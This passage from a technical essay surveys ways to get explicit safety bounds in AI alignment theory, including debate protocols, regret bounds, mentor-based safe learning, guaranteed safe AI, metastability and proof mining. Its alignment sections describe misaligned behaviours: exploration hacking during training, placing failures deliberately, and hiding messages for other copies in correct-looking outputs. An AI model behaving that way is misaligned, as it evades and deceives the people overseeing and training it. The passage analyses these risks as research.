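4. A system with error rate ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The debate theorems support claim 2. Claim 1 concerns the gap between the limit and the actual training run, which more computing power may not close. The main worry is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. One proposed test is to freeze one debater and train the other against it for longer. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is evidence against exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues don't think a developer could make a strong case along these lines yet.

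### What the debate theorem counts

In the original form of debate, one debater splits a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to attack, and this repeats until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the main weakness of this method with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. It divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so they know one of these claims must be false. But neither can find out which, because factoring large numbers is too hard, so the honest debater can't point to the flaw and loses.

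The new protocol gives the debaters different jobs. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover then says whether a probability is too high, too low or about right, and picks a subclaim to continue with. It earns reward only if it correctly identifies the direction of an error. If one of q intervals hides a factor, the estimator can assign each a probability of 1/q. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can earn little reward by disputing these estimates.

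The theorem has two main conditions. The prover must have an available strategy that answers every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that if each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most p, the conclusion drawn from those answers is wrong with probability at most ρ·p, for a fixed number ρ. Then the prover answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly at every approximate equilibrium in which it commits to its strategy first.

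The estimator's strategy can call the prover's model as a subroutine. For a question of n bits, with q subclaims at each of d levels, one debate takes on the order of

q · 2^(3q) · n · d³ / η², where η = ε/ρ^(d+1),

calls to the debaters. Suppose every claim rests on five subclaims, all of them true, and stands as long as at least three hold. Then ρ is 5/3. With nine levels, the complete argument has 5⁹, or about 2 million, basic steps. For ε = 0.01, η is about 0.00006, and for a question of 1,000 bits the formula gives 3 × 10¹⁹ calls, if the hidden constant is 1.

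An older protocol, in which a debater writes out the whole argument, needs a number of calls roughly proportional to the argument's length, or about 2 million here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise savings only for very stable arguments. With five subclaims per claim and ρ = 5/3, the savings begin at 72 levels, when the full argument has about 10⁵⁰ steps. If a claim needs all five subclaims to hold, ρ is 5 and the formula never gives a saving. The human judge has much less work, because they settle only one basic step per debate.

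The formula determines how accurate the equilibrium must be, but not how much training is needed to reach it. In the example, guaranteeing that the prover is right at least 95% of the time requires that neither debater can gain more than 0.00006 by changing strategy, and that both conditions of the theorem hold on all but one question in 16,500.

Even if the conditions fail, the theorem guarantees that a capable enough estimator keeps the prover's average payoff below a known threshold, so the developer can tell from the payoffs whether training has succeeded. But the developer would have to measure that average to within about 0.00006. By Hoeffding's inequality, doing this with 99.9% confidence would take about 4 billion debates, each judged by a human, if payoffs range from −1 to 1. In practice, a model would have to replace most of the human judges, and its errors would need a bound too.

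The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three coauthors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the separate probability of each subclaim.

### What the programme has produced

One later result has explicit constants. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must read. For any question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, which is 43 bits for a trillion gates. This is a finite and very low bound on the judge's effort, but it doesn't cover the debaters' computing time or training.

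The institute has also funded work elsewhere through its Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million. The first grants went out on 20 February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the total as 60 projects and £27 million.

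In mid-2026 Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist and an inventor of debate, left to found a nonprofit called Resolution with other members of the alignment team and the research group Timaeus. Resolution still wants asymptotic guarantees, which it describes as assurance that training converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as data and training time are large enough. Such theorems exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't plan to fill that gap. Instead, it will make assumptions about training, prove guarantees under them, and try to bring real training closer to them. Much of the funding for this, described in Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, will pay for AI systems that do the research. Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments,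 because a proof can be checked.

In the same interview, Irving said that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent system, and that obfuscated arguments have no good solution. His view is harsher than the prover–estimator paper suggests, but compatible with it. The paper's protocol protects users from unstable arguments by rejecting them, and nobody knows how many important truths can be supported only by unstable arguments. The programme has so far produced theorems with strong conditions but no complete safety case.

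*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), which comes from outside the institute, points out another gap. Debate theory mostly studies a game with a known judge, but real debaters have to learn what the judge accepts. In some of the paper's examples, debaters can learn this with a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate, but cannot learn it at all if they compete.

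Judging errors also lead to more mistakes than they would in ordinary online learning. For any d > 1, there are problems where the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d·k mistakes if the judge errs k times. If d is 20 and the judge is wrong in 1% of a million debates, the learner makes about 200,000 mistakes, ignoring constants. On a comparable problem, an ordinary online learner with true labels would make about 10,500. A safety case therefore can't assume that a judge who is right 99% of the time produces an equally accurate system.

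### When no single decision matters much

Claim 3 of the safety case, about the error rate during deployment, comes from an argument by Paul Christiano. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small set of decisions matters little, so that only average behaviour over a long time counts. This requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt their training or seize resources before their developers can retrain them.

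In this setting a regret bound is the right kind of guarantee. Let s be the most that a single decision can cost, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within

C · s · k · √T

for some constant C. The argument goes like this:

1. For each decision, define its cost as the value lost by making this decision, rather than the aligned one, if the system is aligned from then on.
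2. Start with a run in which every decision is aligned, and put in the system's actual decisions one by one. The value lost at each replacement is the cost of that decision, so the total loss is the sum of these costs.
3. If training could measure these costs exactly, the total would be an ordinary regret. For convex problems, where following the slope downhill leads to the best solution, standard training methods have regret of order √T.

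Suppose a decision can cost at most one dollar, retraining takes effect after 100 decisions, and C is 1. The total loss over a billion decisions is then at most about $3.2 million, or a third of a cent per decision. If one decision can cost a billion dollars, the bound is still true but no longer useful, because the same formula allows a loss of 3 × 10¹⁵ dollars, far more than the world produces in a year.

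Christiano acknowledges that step 3 doesn't hold for neural networks, because their training isn't convex, but expects something similar to hold if an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. Christiano thinks any satisfactory alignment method has to ensure this condition anyway. People also can't measure the harm exactly, since some of it appears only years later. Even when the stakes are low, the world could get worse through thousands of changes, each too small to cause alarm, if people can't understand what the systems are doing.

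Developers can try to make a deployment low-stakes. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the research system works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a datacentre with no outside connection, then sends back a report. The developers then reset everything. This limits what one decision can do and how far decisions can build on each other.

### Failures that a system can place

Suppose a theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. A system that makes a billion decisions may then fail 100,000 times, which may be acceptable if the failures are small and scattered. But suppose three failures in a row cause a disaster. If failures are independent, the expected number of such runs in a billion decisions is 10⁹ × 10⁻¹², or 0.001. A system that can choose where to fail could satisfy the same theorem and still cause the disaster with only three of its 100,000 failures.

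Learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as if they occurred at random, like the examples in the data. Researchers at UK AISI recognize that the worst case for safety is a capable system that controls where the errors occur. The institute's *Learning Theory* lists as an open problem how to limit what a system can do in the remaining cases. One of its suggestions is to apply online training methods to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out.

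A misaligned system could cause harm even with an error rate of zero. Many tasks have several correct solutions, and UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a system could choose harmful ones, for example solutions that leave openings for later attacks or hide messages for other copies of itself. If a programming task has 1,000 correct solutions, the choice among them can carry almost 10 bits, so 1,000 such tasks can carry more than a kilobyte of hidden text. A proposed remedy is to force the system to choose at random among the acceptable solutions, which requires a theorem about the distribution of its choices as well as their correctness.

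The failure rate could also be made so low that it doesn't matter where the failures fall. For the chance of any failure in a billion decisions to be below 1%, the rate has to be about 10⁻¹¹ per decision. Testing can't establish this directly, since reaching 95% confidence would take about 300 billion tests without a failure, and the system would have to behave the same way in tests as in use.

### Theorems built for irreversible harm

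Several groups have proved theorems for settings where one mistake can be fatal. Most of these theorems, like delegative reinforcement learning, rely on a mentor who knows what is safe.

In 2020 Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a pessimistic agent that keeps a set of plausible world models and chooses the policy with the best result under the worst of them. It sometimes hands control to a mentor. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never causes certain kinds of unprecedented event, starting from the first step. The guarantee of usefulness is asymptotic: the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and the share of decisions it hands over tends to zero. This division is sensible because a slow start only reduces reward somewhat. However, how pessimistic the agent has to be depends on its prior weights, which no program can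 compute for a universal prior.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda later applied a similar idea to imitation. Their imitator keeps several plausible models of a human demonstrator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and with the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the true model is always among those the imitator keeps. If the imitator asks the demonstrator with probability θ at some step, no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. Over a whole run, these factors multiply to at most e^Σθ. If the probabilities of asking add up to no more than 5, any event is at most about 148 times as likely as under the demonstrator, so a disaster the demonstrator would cause with probability one in a million has a probability of at most 0.015%. The bound holds for any kind of disaster, even one nobody has thought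 of. But the factor grows exponentially with the sum of these probabilities, so this simple argument is useful only if the imitator learns quickly. Keeping more models makes it safer to assume that the true one is among them, but the imitator then asks more often.

Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell (2024) let the reward in each round be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply these chances instead of adding them to get the chance of surviving the whole run. With a 1% risk per round, the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is about 0.004%. They prove that in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help in a fixed share of rounds or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by ordinary online methods, and the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, then as the run gets longer, the agent's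 chance of survival approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds in which it asks for help tends to zero. The theorem includes rates but leaves constants unspecified, so it can't be used to calculate the risk for a run of a given length.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) do without a mentor. They want a filter that blocks an action if its probability of harm may be too high under the true hypothesis, which nobody knows. For independent data, they prove a bound that holds once there is enough data, without saying how much that is. For arbitrary data, a finite bound follows in three steps:

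1. Take the probability that the weighted average of all hypotheses gave to the data so far, and divide it by the probability that the true hypothesis gave. This ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.
2. The current weight of the true hypothesis is its prior weight divided by this ratio. With probability 99%, it therefore always stays above a hundredth of its prior weight.
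3. The average forecast of harm is at least the true hypothesis's weight times its own forecast. The true probability of harm is therefore at most 100 times the average forecast, divided by the prior weight.

If the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻²⁰, the filter has to block every action with an average forecast of harm above about 10⁻¹⁴ to keep the true probability of harm below one in a million. For a hypothesis of 1,000 bits, the threshold falls to about 10⁻³⁰⁹, and the filter would block practically everything. The bound doesn't limit false alarms, so a filter that blocks everything still satisfies it. The bound also applies to each action separately, so a billion actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, could still lead to 1,000 expected disasters.

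Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) offers a safety argument for such a predictor. The argument bounds how much hidden goals in the predictor could raise the log-odds of harm, but it measures safety against the beliefs an ideal Bayesian would have given the data, not against the truth. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or finite corrections to the accuracy claims. Those corrections would be a large part of the risk for someone about to deploy the predictor.

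### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues argued in 2024 that dangerous AI systems need quantitative guarantees. In their framework, guaranteed safe AI, a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof, or at least a checkable bound on the probability of harm. The framework is designed to give a finite bound, which it requires before deployment.

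The case for this approach resembles the case for safety engineering in other fields. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log that many hours, so engineers calculate the rate from models of the parts and how they fail. AI systems are even harder to test because they may recognize a test and behave differently. A proof covers all the inputs in its model, including those no tester would think of. Cryptographers already give explicit bounds on an attacker's chance of success.

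Critics reply that the necessary world models don't exist. Engineers can model a wing or a valve, but no one can model, to an accuracy of one in a billion, how a text will affect its readers or what an unfamiliar molecule will do in a human body. A proof about the model applies to the world only as far as the model is accurate. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something that matters, a proof that the risk under the model is below one in a billion can't show that the overall risk is below about 1% without further evidence about what was left out.

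The same difficulty can arise inside the computer. Suppose someone proves that training always ends in a safe network, but the proof treats training as a smooth curve. Real training moves in steps, so near a point where the curve could turn either way, one step may carry the network to the other side and lead to different behaviour.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI have two answers. One is that a world model can be deliberately vague, giving a range of possibilities where knowledge is incomplete, much as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do. A vaguer model, though, leads to a weaker bound or a more restricted system. The other is that the first applications can be narrow, such as running a power grid, for which engineers already have good models. But a guarantee for a power grid doesn't cover an assistant that writes code and talks to people.

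## Turning an asymptotic statement into a finite one

When an application needs a number and the available theorem gives only a limit, someone has to look for a finite version. Sometimes the version they want doesn't exist, and trying to prove it wastes time. Checking for an impossibility result first is useful because most such results leave a narrower or weaker statement that may still be provable.

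### Rates that no program can compute

Specker's sequence adds up 2^(−k) for every program k that has stopped so far. It has no computable rate of convergence, because we could use one to calculate which programs ever stop. We can test other conjectures that a computable rate exists in the same way. If having the rate would let us solve a problem that no program can solve, there is no computable rate. The argument that logical induction has no computable rate follows this pattern.

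One way to get a finite bound is to restrict the class of programs. If program k counts only when it stops within 2^k steps, then by step 2^k we know which of the first k programs count. The remaining programs can add at most 2^(−k) in total, so 2^k steps are enough to bring the error down to at most 2^(−k), which gives an explicit convergence rate.

Another way is to assume that we know the limit. Specker's sequence never falls, so once it comes within 0.01 of its limit, it stays there. Anyone who knew the limit could run the sequence until it came that close. This works only because the sequence can't move away again. A logical inductor's price for a provable sentence has a known limit of $1, but the price can come close to $1 and then drop back, and there is still no computable waiting time.

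If neither change is acceptable, the conjectured guarantee has to be something weaker than a rate, such as a bound on the number of swings.

### Lower bounds on data

A lack of data can rule out a finite bound even for a learner with unlimited computing power. Suppose an action is either safe or has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. Until the first disaster, both cases look the same, so a method that recognizes the safe action as safe will also call the dangerous one safe. Any method needs about 6.9 million trials to get the chance of this mistake below 0.1%, and each trial could cause the disaster.

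Larger classes need more data. In the extreme case, the class contains every rule that answers yes or no to 30-bit inputs. There are about 1.07 billion inputs, and a learner can't infer anything about the answers it hasn't seen from those it has, because the class contains a rule for every combination of answers. Averaged over all rules, any learner is therefore wrong on half of the inputs it hasn't seen. An error rate of 1% requires seeing 98% of all inputs, which takes about 4.2 billion random examples.

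If we know that some program of at most 1,000 bits computes the rule, about 70,000 random examples will almost certainly rule out every program of that size that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, however long the inputs are. Each such program agrees with n random examples with probability at most 0.99^n. There are about 2^1,001 programs of at most 1,000 bits, so the chance that any of the wrong ones agrees with all n examples is at most 2^1,001 × 0.99^n, which is below 0.1% for n = 70,000.

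A stronger assumption can reduce the number much further. Suppose the rule outputs yes for every input at or above some threshold, and the learner can choose which inputs to ask about. Each question halves the range that could contain the threshold, so the learner finds it exactly after 30 questions.

Someone who doesn't want to restrict the class can aim for low regret instead of low error. The regret bound for Hedge, for example, holds for any data.

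### Lower bounds on computing time

Even when there is enough data, finding the rule may take too long. Kosoy's point that efficient algorithms can't learn all short, fast programs comes from cryptography. The cipher AES scrambles a 128-bit block using a secret key, which can also be 128 bits long. Each key defines a rule that maps a block to the first bit of its scrambled version. By the calculation above, about 9,600 examples are enough to single out a rule that is right on 99% of inputs. But trying every key, at 10¹⁸ keys a second, would take about 11 trillion years.

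A much faster learner would break the cipher. If it correctly predicted the first bit of 60% of new blocks, an attacker could use it to distinguish AES from a source of random bits, which nobody can predict correctly more than half the time.

AES has a fixed key length, so it can't refute a conjecture about what happens as programs get longer. That takes a family of functions with longer and longer keys, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm learns all short, fast programs. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm can find a short program that fits the examples, and by the counting argument the program will predict well. Settling the question without assumptions therefore requires either ruling out one-way functions or proving P ≠ NP. A user who only wants to know whether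 an efficient bound is realistic should assume that one-way functions exist.

Some useful classes avoid the problem. Suppose the answer depends on whether an unknown subset of 1,000 input bits contains an odd number of 1s. About 1,010 random examples almost always determine the subset, and solving a system of linear equations finds it in roughly a billion steps. But if a tenth of the answers are wrong, finding the subset becomes so hard that cryptographers have based ciphers on the task.

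Letting the learner see more of the computation also helps. Suppose a circuit of 1,000 logic gates computes the answer, and the learner sees the output of every gate. Each gate combines two earlier signals. If there are about 1,000 signals to choose from, there are only about 8 million possibilities for which two it combines and how. The learner can identify the gates one at a time. Without the gate outputs, one can still keep the bound on data by giving up the bound on computing time.

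### From rates to metastability

If we can't prove a rate, there are several weaker kinds of finite statement. One is a mistake bound, which limits the number of steps at which the error exceeds the tolerance, but not when they happen. A rate implies a mistake bound, because all the mistakes happen before the waiting time ends.

A swing bound limits how often the value can move by a given amount. If a value swings by 0.2 or more, at least one end of the swing is 0.1 or more from the limit, which counts as a mistake. Each step can be an end of at most two swings, so m mistakes allow at most 2m swings. But a bound on swings doesn't limit the number of mistakes. A sequence that is 0 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps and 1 afterwards has one swing and 10¹⁰⁰ mistakes.

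If a sequence never decreases, as with Specker's, its error never increases, so all the mistakes come at the start. Counting them is as hard as computing the rate of convergence. But if the sequence also stays between 0 and 1, it can't make ten separate moves of more than 0.1, because they would add up to more than 1.

Metastability turns this count into a statement about time. The user chooses a function F with F(N) > N, which says how long the values should stay nearly constant if the calm stretch begins at step N. The proof for a rising sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … between 0 and 1 goes like this:

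1. Apply F again and again, starting from 0. The results 0, F(0), F(F(0)) and so on divide the steps into windows.
2. If the sequence rose by more than 0.1 in each of the first ten windows, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible.
3. So in at least one of these windows the rise is at most 0.1. Its first step N is at most F applied nine times to 0, and |a_F(N) − a_N| ≤ 0.1.

For a calm stretch of 100 steps, F(N) = N + 100, and N is at most 900. For a stretch one step longer than the wait before it, F(N) = 2N + 1, and N is at most 511. With F(N) = 2^N, the first five applications of F give bounds of 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the ninth gives an exponential tower of eight 2s, which is too large to write out. The bound is explicit in every case, but its size depends on how long a calm stretch the user asks for.

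The bound of 900 is the best possible because a sequence that jumps by 1/9 at steps 100, 200, and so on up to 900 has a jump in every 100-step stretch that begins before step 900. In *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes*, Neri and Powell (2024) give the general result for rising or falling sequences between −K and K. Getting a change smaller than ε takes at most 2K/ε applications of F, rounded up. In the example, this gives ten applications instead of nine because they require the change to be strictly below 0.1.

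| Form | What it limits, for a tolerance of 0.1 | Rising sequences in [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rate | The step after which the error stays below 0.1 | No common limit, and sometimes no computable one |
| Mistake bound | The number of steps with a larger error | Equivalent to a rate |
| Swing bound | The number of separate moves of more than 0.1 | 9 |
| Metastability | The start of a calm stretch of the requested length | F applied nine times to 0 |

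If a sequence is metastable for every tolerance and every F, it converges. If it did not converge, then for some tolerance, every step N would have a later step at which the value had moved by more than that tolerance. Choosing F(N) to be such a step would mean that the sequence never stayed within the tolerance from N to F(N), so it would not be metastable for that F. The finite form lets N depend on F, whereas convergence requires a single N that works for every F.

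The user can't recognize the calm stretch until it is over, but can make a calm stretch likely by choosing the start at random. Among the first 1,000 windows of 100 steps each, at most nine contain a rise of more than 0.1, so one picked at random is calm with probability at least 99.1%. Someone who needs a system to stay stable for a limited time can use this guarantee, even if the sequence has no computable rate.

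Neri and Powell also point out that a sequence can have a computable bound for metastability but none for swings. Suppose we run all programs side by side and program k stops at step t. From step t to step 2t, we add 2^(−k) to the sequence's value at every odd-numbered step. The sequence converges to 0, but program k causes about t swings, so we could again use a computable swing bound to determine which programs stop.

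Metastability still holds because the programs after the first k can together move the value by at most 2^(−k). If one of the first k moves the value between steps N and F(N), it will not move it again after step 2·F(N), so we can restart from there. After at most k restarts, we find a stretch in which the value moves by at most 2^(−k).

### Swings in a logical inductor's prices

Kosoy's bound limits the winnings of the trader that buys low and sells high, so it also limits how often a price can cross one fixed range. To limit swings anywhere between $0 and $1, we need several traders. Neri and Powell describe the standard method of cutting that whole range into intervals half as wide as the swing, so that every swing completely crosses at least one interval.

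For swings of 20 cents, this takes ten intervals of 10 cents. Suppose the traders for all ten are among the first 20 on the inductor's list and each risks less than a dollar. Each trader can then win at most about $4.2 million, and earns at least 5 cents whenever the price falls through its interval and rises again. That allows at most about 84 million such round trips per interval, or 168 million crossings. Across all ten intervals, the price can therefore make at most about 1.7 billion swings of 20 cents after day 20. This bound is inferred from Kosoy's bound and Neri and Powell's method, not quoted from either.

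The inference also gives metastability. Starting from day 20, applying F about 1.7 billion times is enough, so a calm stretch of 1,000 days begins within about 1.7 trillion days. The bound grows exponentially with the traders' position on the list.

For comparison, an inequality of Joseph Doob's implies that as evidence arrives, an ideal Bayesian reasoner's probability for a fixed claim rises from below 40% to above 60% at most twice on average. The corresponding bound for a logical inductor was 42 million. The Bayesian bound doesn't depend on a list of traders, but it requires the reasoner to know all the logical consequences of its beliefs, the assumption that logical induction was meant to remove.

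### Lin's rule for choosing a form

When the strongest form of convergence is impossible, Lin proposes finding out which modes of convergence are achievable for the problem and requiring a learning method to meet the highest of them. On this view, a method that converges only pointwise is acceptable for the easy raven problem, because no method converges uniformly there, but not for a problem where uniform convergence is possible.

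The rule can also exclude methods for their early behavior. Suppose a method answers "no" to whether all ravens are black until it has observed a million black ones, then answers "yes" until a nonblack raven appears. In the easy raven problem, it reaches the truth in every world. But if the first nonblack raven is the two-millionth bird, the method starts with the right answer and switches to the wrong one after a million birds. Lin calls convergence stable if a method never gives up a true answer. The simple method that answers "yes" until a nonblack raven appears is stable, so Lin's rule excludes the method that waits for a million black ravens.

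Lin proves that four of the nine modes considered are still achievable when a hidden white raven rules out pointwise convergence. Only methods that eventually generalize from black ravens to all ravens achieve the highest of these four. An impossibility result for one mode therefore doesn't make all methods equally good.

For conjectures, the rule suggests looking for a rate first and moving down to mistakes, swings and metastability only when there is reason to think the stronger form fails. But reaching the highest mode doesn't limit the waiting time, because a method that suspends judgment for the first 10¹⁰⁰ birds is also stable and converges in every world of the easy problem. The rule also applies only to a fixed problem, so it doesn't help in choosing between a rate for a small hypothesis class and a swing bound for a large one. Neither implies the other, and the choice depends on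 what the user needs the theorem for.

### Extracting bounds from existing proofs

A proof of a limit theorem often contains a finite bound that its author never worked out. Proof mining is the branch of logic that extracts such bounds. It grew out of Georg Kreisel's work in the 1950s, and Ulrich Kohlenbach turned it into a systematic programme from the 1990s on. *A systematic way of analysing proofs in probability theory* (Neri, Oliva and Pischke, 2026) puts the number of applications in the hundreds.

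The usual proof that the rising sequence converges is by contradiction. If it didn't converge, it would rise by more than some fixed amount, say 0.1, infinitely often, and would exceed 1. Ten such rises are enough for a contradiction, so replacing "infinitely often" with "ten times" in the proof gives the metastability bound.

The first step is generally to restate the conclusion so that a finite check can confirm any proposed N. Metastability allows this because only the steps from N to F(N) matter, whereas checking N for convergence would mean looking at every later step. The second step is to follow the proof and record how much of each infinite assumption it uses.

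General theorems called metatheorems guarantee that this conversion works for every proof in a suitable formal system. Neri and colleagues extend them to statements that hold with probability one. For example, "the process converges with probability one" becomes a bound on the time by which a stretch of little change begins, with probability greater than 1 − λ, for any λ the user chooses. The bound doesn't depend on the underlying probability space. The extracted bounds are true even if the proof uses a principle of "uniform boundedness" that is false in ordinary set theory.

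Much of the recent work concerns martingales, random sequences whose expected next value always equals the current one. Examples include a gambler's fortune in a fair game and an ideal Bayesian's probability for a fixed claim. Doob proved that martingales converge with probability one if their average size stays bounded. In general there is no computable rate of convergence, but Neri and Powell prove a metastable version of the theorem. If the average size stays below K, then after at most c·(K/(λε))² applications of F, rounded up, a stretch begins on which the values change by less than ε with probability greater than 1 − λ.

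They leave c unspecified, though they note that one can calculate it. If the martingale stays between 0 and 1, as probabilities do, a short argument gives a bound without a hidden constant:

1. Divide time into m windows by applying F repeatedly. The changes over different windows are uncorrelated, so their average squares add up to at most 1/4.
2. At least one window therefore has an average squared change of at most 1/(4m).
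3. By another inequality of Doob's, the chance that two values in this window differ by ε or more is at most 1/(mε²).

For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, m = 2,000, so a calm stretch of 100 steps begins within the first 200,000 steps. The general formula would give 40,000·c applications of F, so knowing the range of the values removes the constant c and improves how the bound depends on λ.

Neri and colleagues list further results on laws of large numbers, stochastic optimization and the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. Researchers use the last of these to prove that random training procedures converge, including methods for finding equilibria of games and stochastic gradient descent, the basis of most neural network training. Such proofs usually need assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy, and a bound mined from them needs the same assumptions. In alignment theory, the AIQI theorem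 looks like a good candidate for mining, because it relies on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, whose proof uses martingale convergence. Mining it would probably give a metastability bound rather than the waiting time a user would most want.

### What explicit bounds cost for the primes

The odd Goldbach problem shows how much work it can take to turn a proof for all sufficiently large numbers into one that covers every case. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested, in effect, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. For example, 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. In 1937 Ivan Vinogradov proved this for every sufficiently large odd number, without saying how large.

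Vinogradov's student Konstantin Borozdkin gave the first explicit threshold, 3^(3^15), which has about 6.8 million digits. This made the problem finite, since only the odd numbers below the threshold were left to check, but no computer could ever check them all. In 1989 Chen Jingrun and Wang Tianze lowered the threshold to about 10^43,000, and in 2002 Liu Ming-Chit and Wang lowered it to about 10^1,346, which still left far too many numbers for a computer to check.

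Harald Helfgott closed the gap in 2013. His explicit estimates eventually covered every odd number above 10²⁷, and he and David Platt checked the odd numbers up to about 8.9 × 10³⁰ by computer. Testing each number individually would have been impossible, so they relied on other researchers' earlier confirmation that every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes. They then needed only a few trillion primes, spaced less than 4 × 10¹⁸ apart, so that subtracting a suitable one from any odd number in the range would leave an even number covered by the earlier check.

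The full result came 76 years after Vinogradov's, but a conditional proof came sooner. In 1997 Jean-Marc Deshouillers, Gove Effinger, Herman te Riele and Dmitrii Zinoviev proved the statement for all odd numbers above 5, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports that Alpöge's Lean proof of November 2026 covers this generalized version too. The 1997 theorem therefore no longer needs its assumption.

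The new proof should also improve many explicit estimates. Tao's slides quote a 2022 theorem by Andrew Fiori, Habiba Kadiri and Joshua Swidinsky that bounds the difference between x and the sum of the logarithms of all primes up to x. At x = e^1,000, it limits the relative error to about 7 × 10⁻⁷. A bound that Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, limits it to about 3 × 10⁻²¹³. Anyone whose finite theorem depends on estimates like the one from 2022 can now try to replace them with stronger ones. Tao's project is meant to make such updates routine.

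### Explicit number theory with AI

Volunteers and AI tools write Lean proofs on the public side of Tao's network. By May 2026, they had proved several classical estimates and entered many other published results as statements without proofs. On the internal side, a small group at the University of California, Los Angeles, extracts "pipelines" that turn one type of bound into another (Tao, 2026, *Experimental refactoring of LCM.lean*).

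A completed proof about highly abundant numbers has the same structure as the Goldbach proof. A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. The proof shows that the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n is highly abundant exactly when n is at most 70, or lies between 81 and 96, 125 and 148, or 169 and 172. Explicit estimates about primes cover every n from 896,932 on, and computer calculations cover the rest. Lean has checked the whole argument except for one published estimate, which it takes as given.

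The checking has also turned up errors in the literature. Most are minor, but some slightly weakened the published results. Many numerical tables were wrong in the last digit because they were computed with ordinary rounded computer arithmetic. The project now worsens each tabulated bound by a small safety margin, such as 1%, and lets the margin grow along the chain of results, so correcting an earlier result rarely breaks a later theorem. Users of finite alignment bounds could do the same, because a slightly worse constant usually matters much less than a false one.

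AI does a growing share of this work. In January 2026, Alex Kontorovich claimed a task and reported 19 minutes later that AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, had solved it (Monticone, Tao and Kontorovich, 2026). By June, AI was completing almost every proof task in the project within hours, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026). Only weeks earlier, expert volunteers had needed weeks for such tasks. Tedium is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for leaving constants unspecified.

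The proofs are correct but often hard to reuse. They can run hundreds of lines longer than a human's, and reading and organizing them has become the bottleneck. The same article describes an expert's review of an algebraic geometry proof in which an AI needed a fact of the form A = B but proved only that B = 0 if A = 0, which was enough for that theorem but useless for most others.

A proof of an explicit bound that works only for the current constants has to be redone whenever one of them improves. Tao's students are building AI pipelines that adapt existing proofs to new constants. In May 2026, the pipelines took several hours of computation to find an argument that worked. They did well when the constants changed only a little, but didn't always find the best possible bound.

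## Checking whether a bound means anything at real sizes

An explicit bound can still be useless. A reader can check by substituting the sizes of the intended application and comparing the result with what is known without the theorem. For example, an error rate never exceeds 100%, and an attack on a cipher takes at least one step. A theorem is therefore vacuous, meaning true but uninformative, at sizes where it only limits the error to 300% or only excludes attacks shorter than a thousandth of a step.

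If the theorem leaves a constant C unspecified, C = 1 is a reasonable first value to try. A bound that is vacuous at C = 1 is useful only if the actual constant is unusually small, and one that looks good should still be informative at C = 1,000. Readers can also check whether an older theorem or a direct test would give the same assurance with less work.

Cryptographers have made such calculations a habit since the 1990s, because they have to choose key lengths.

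### Asymptotic and concrete security

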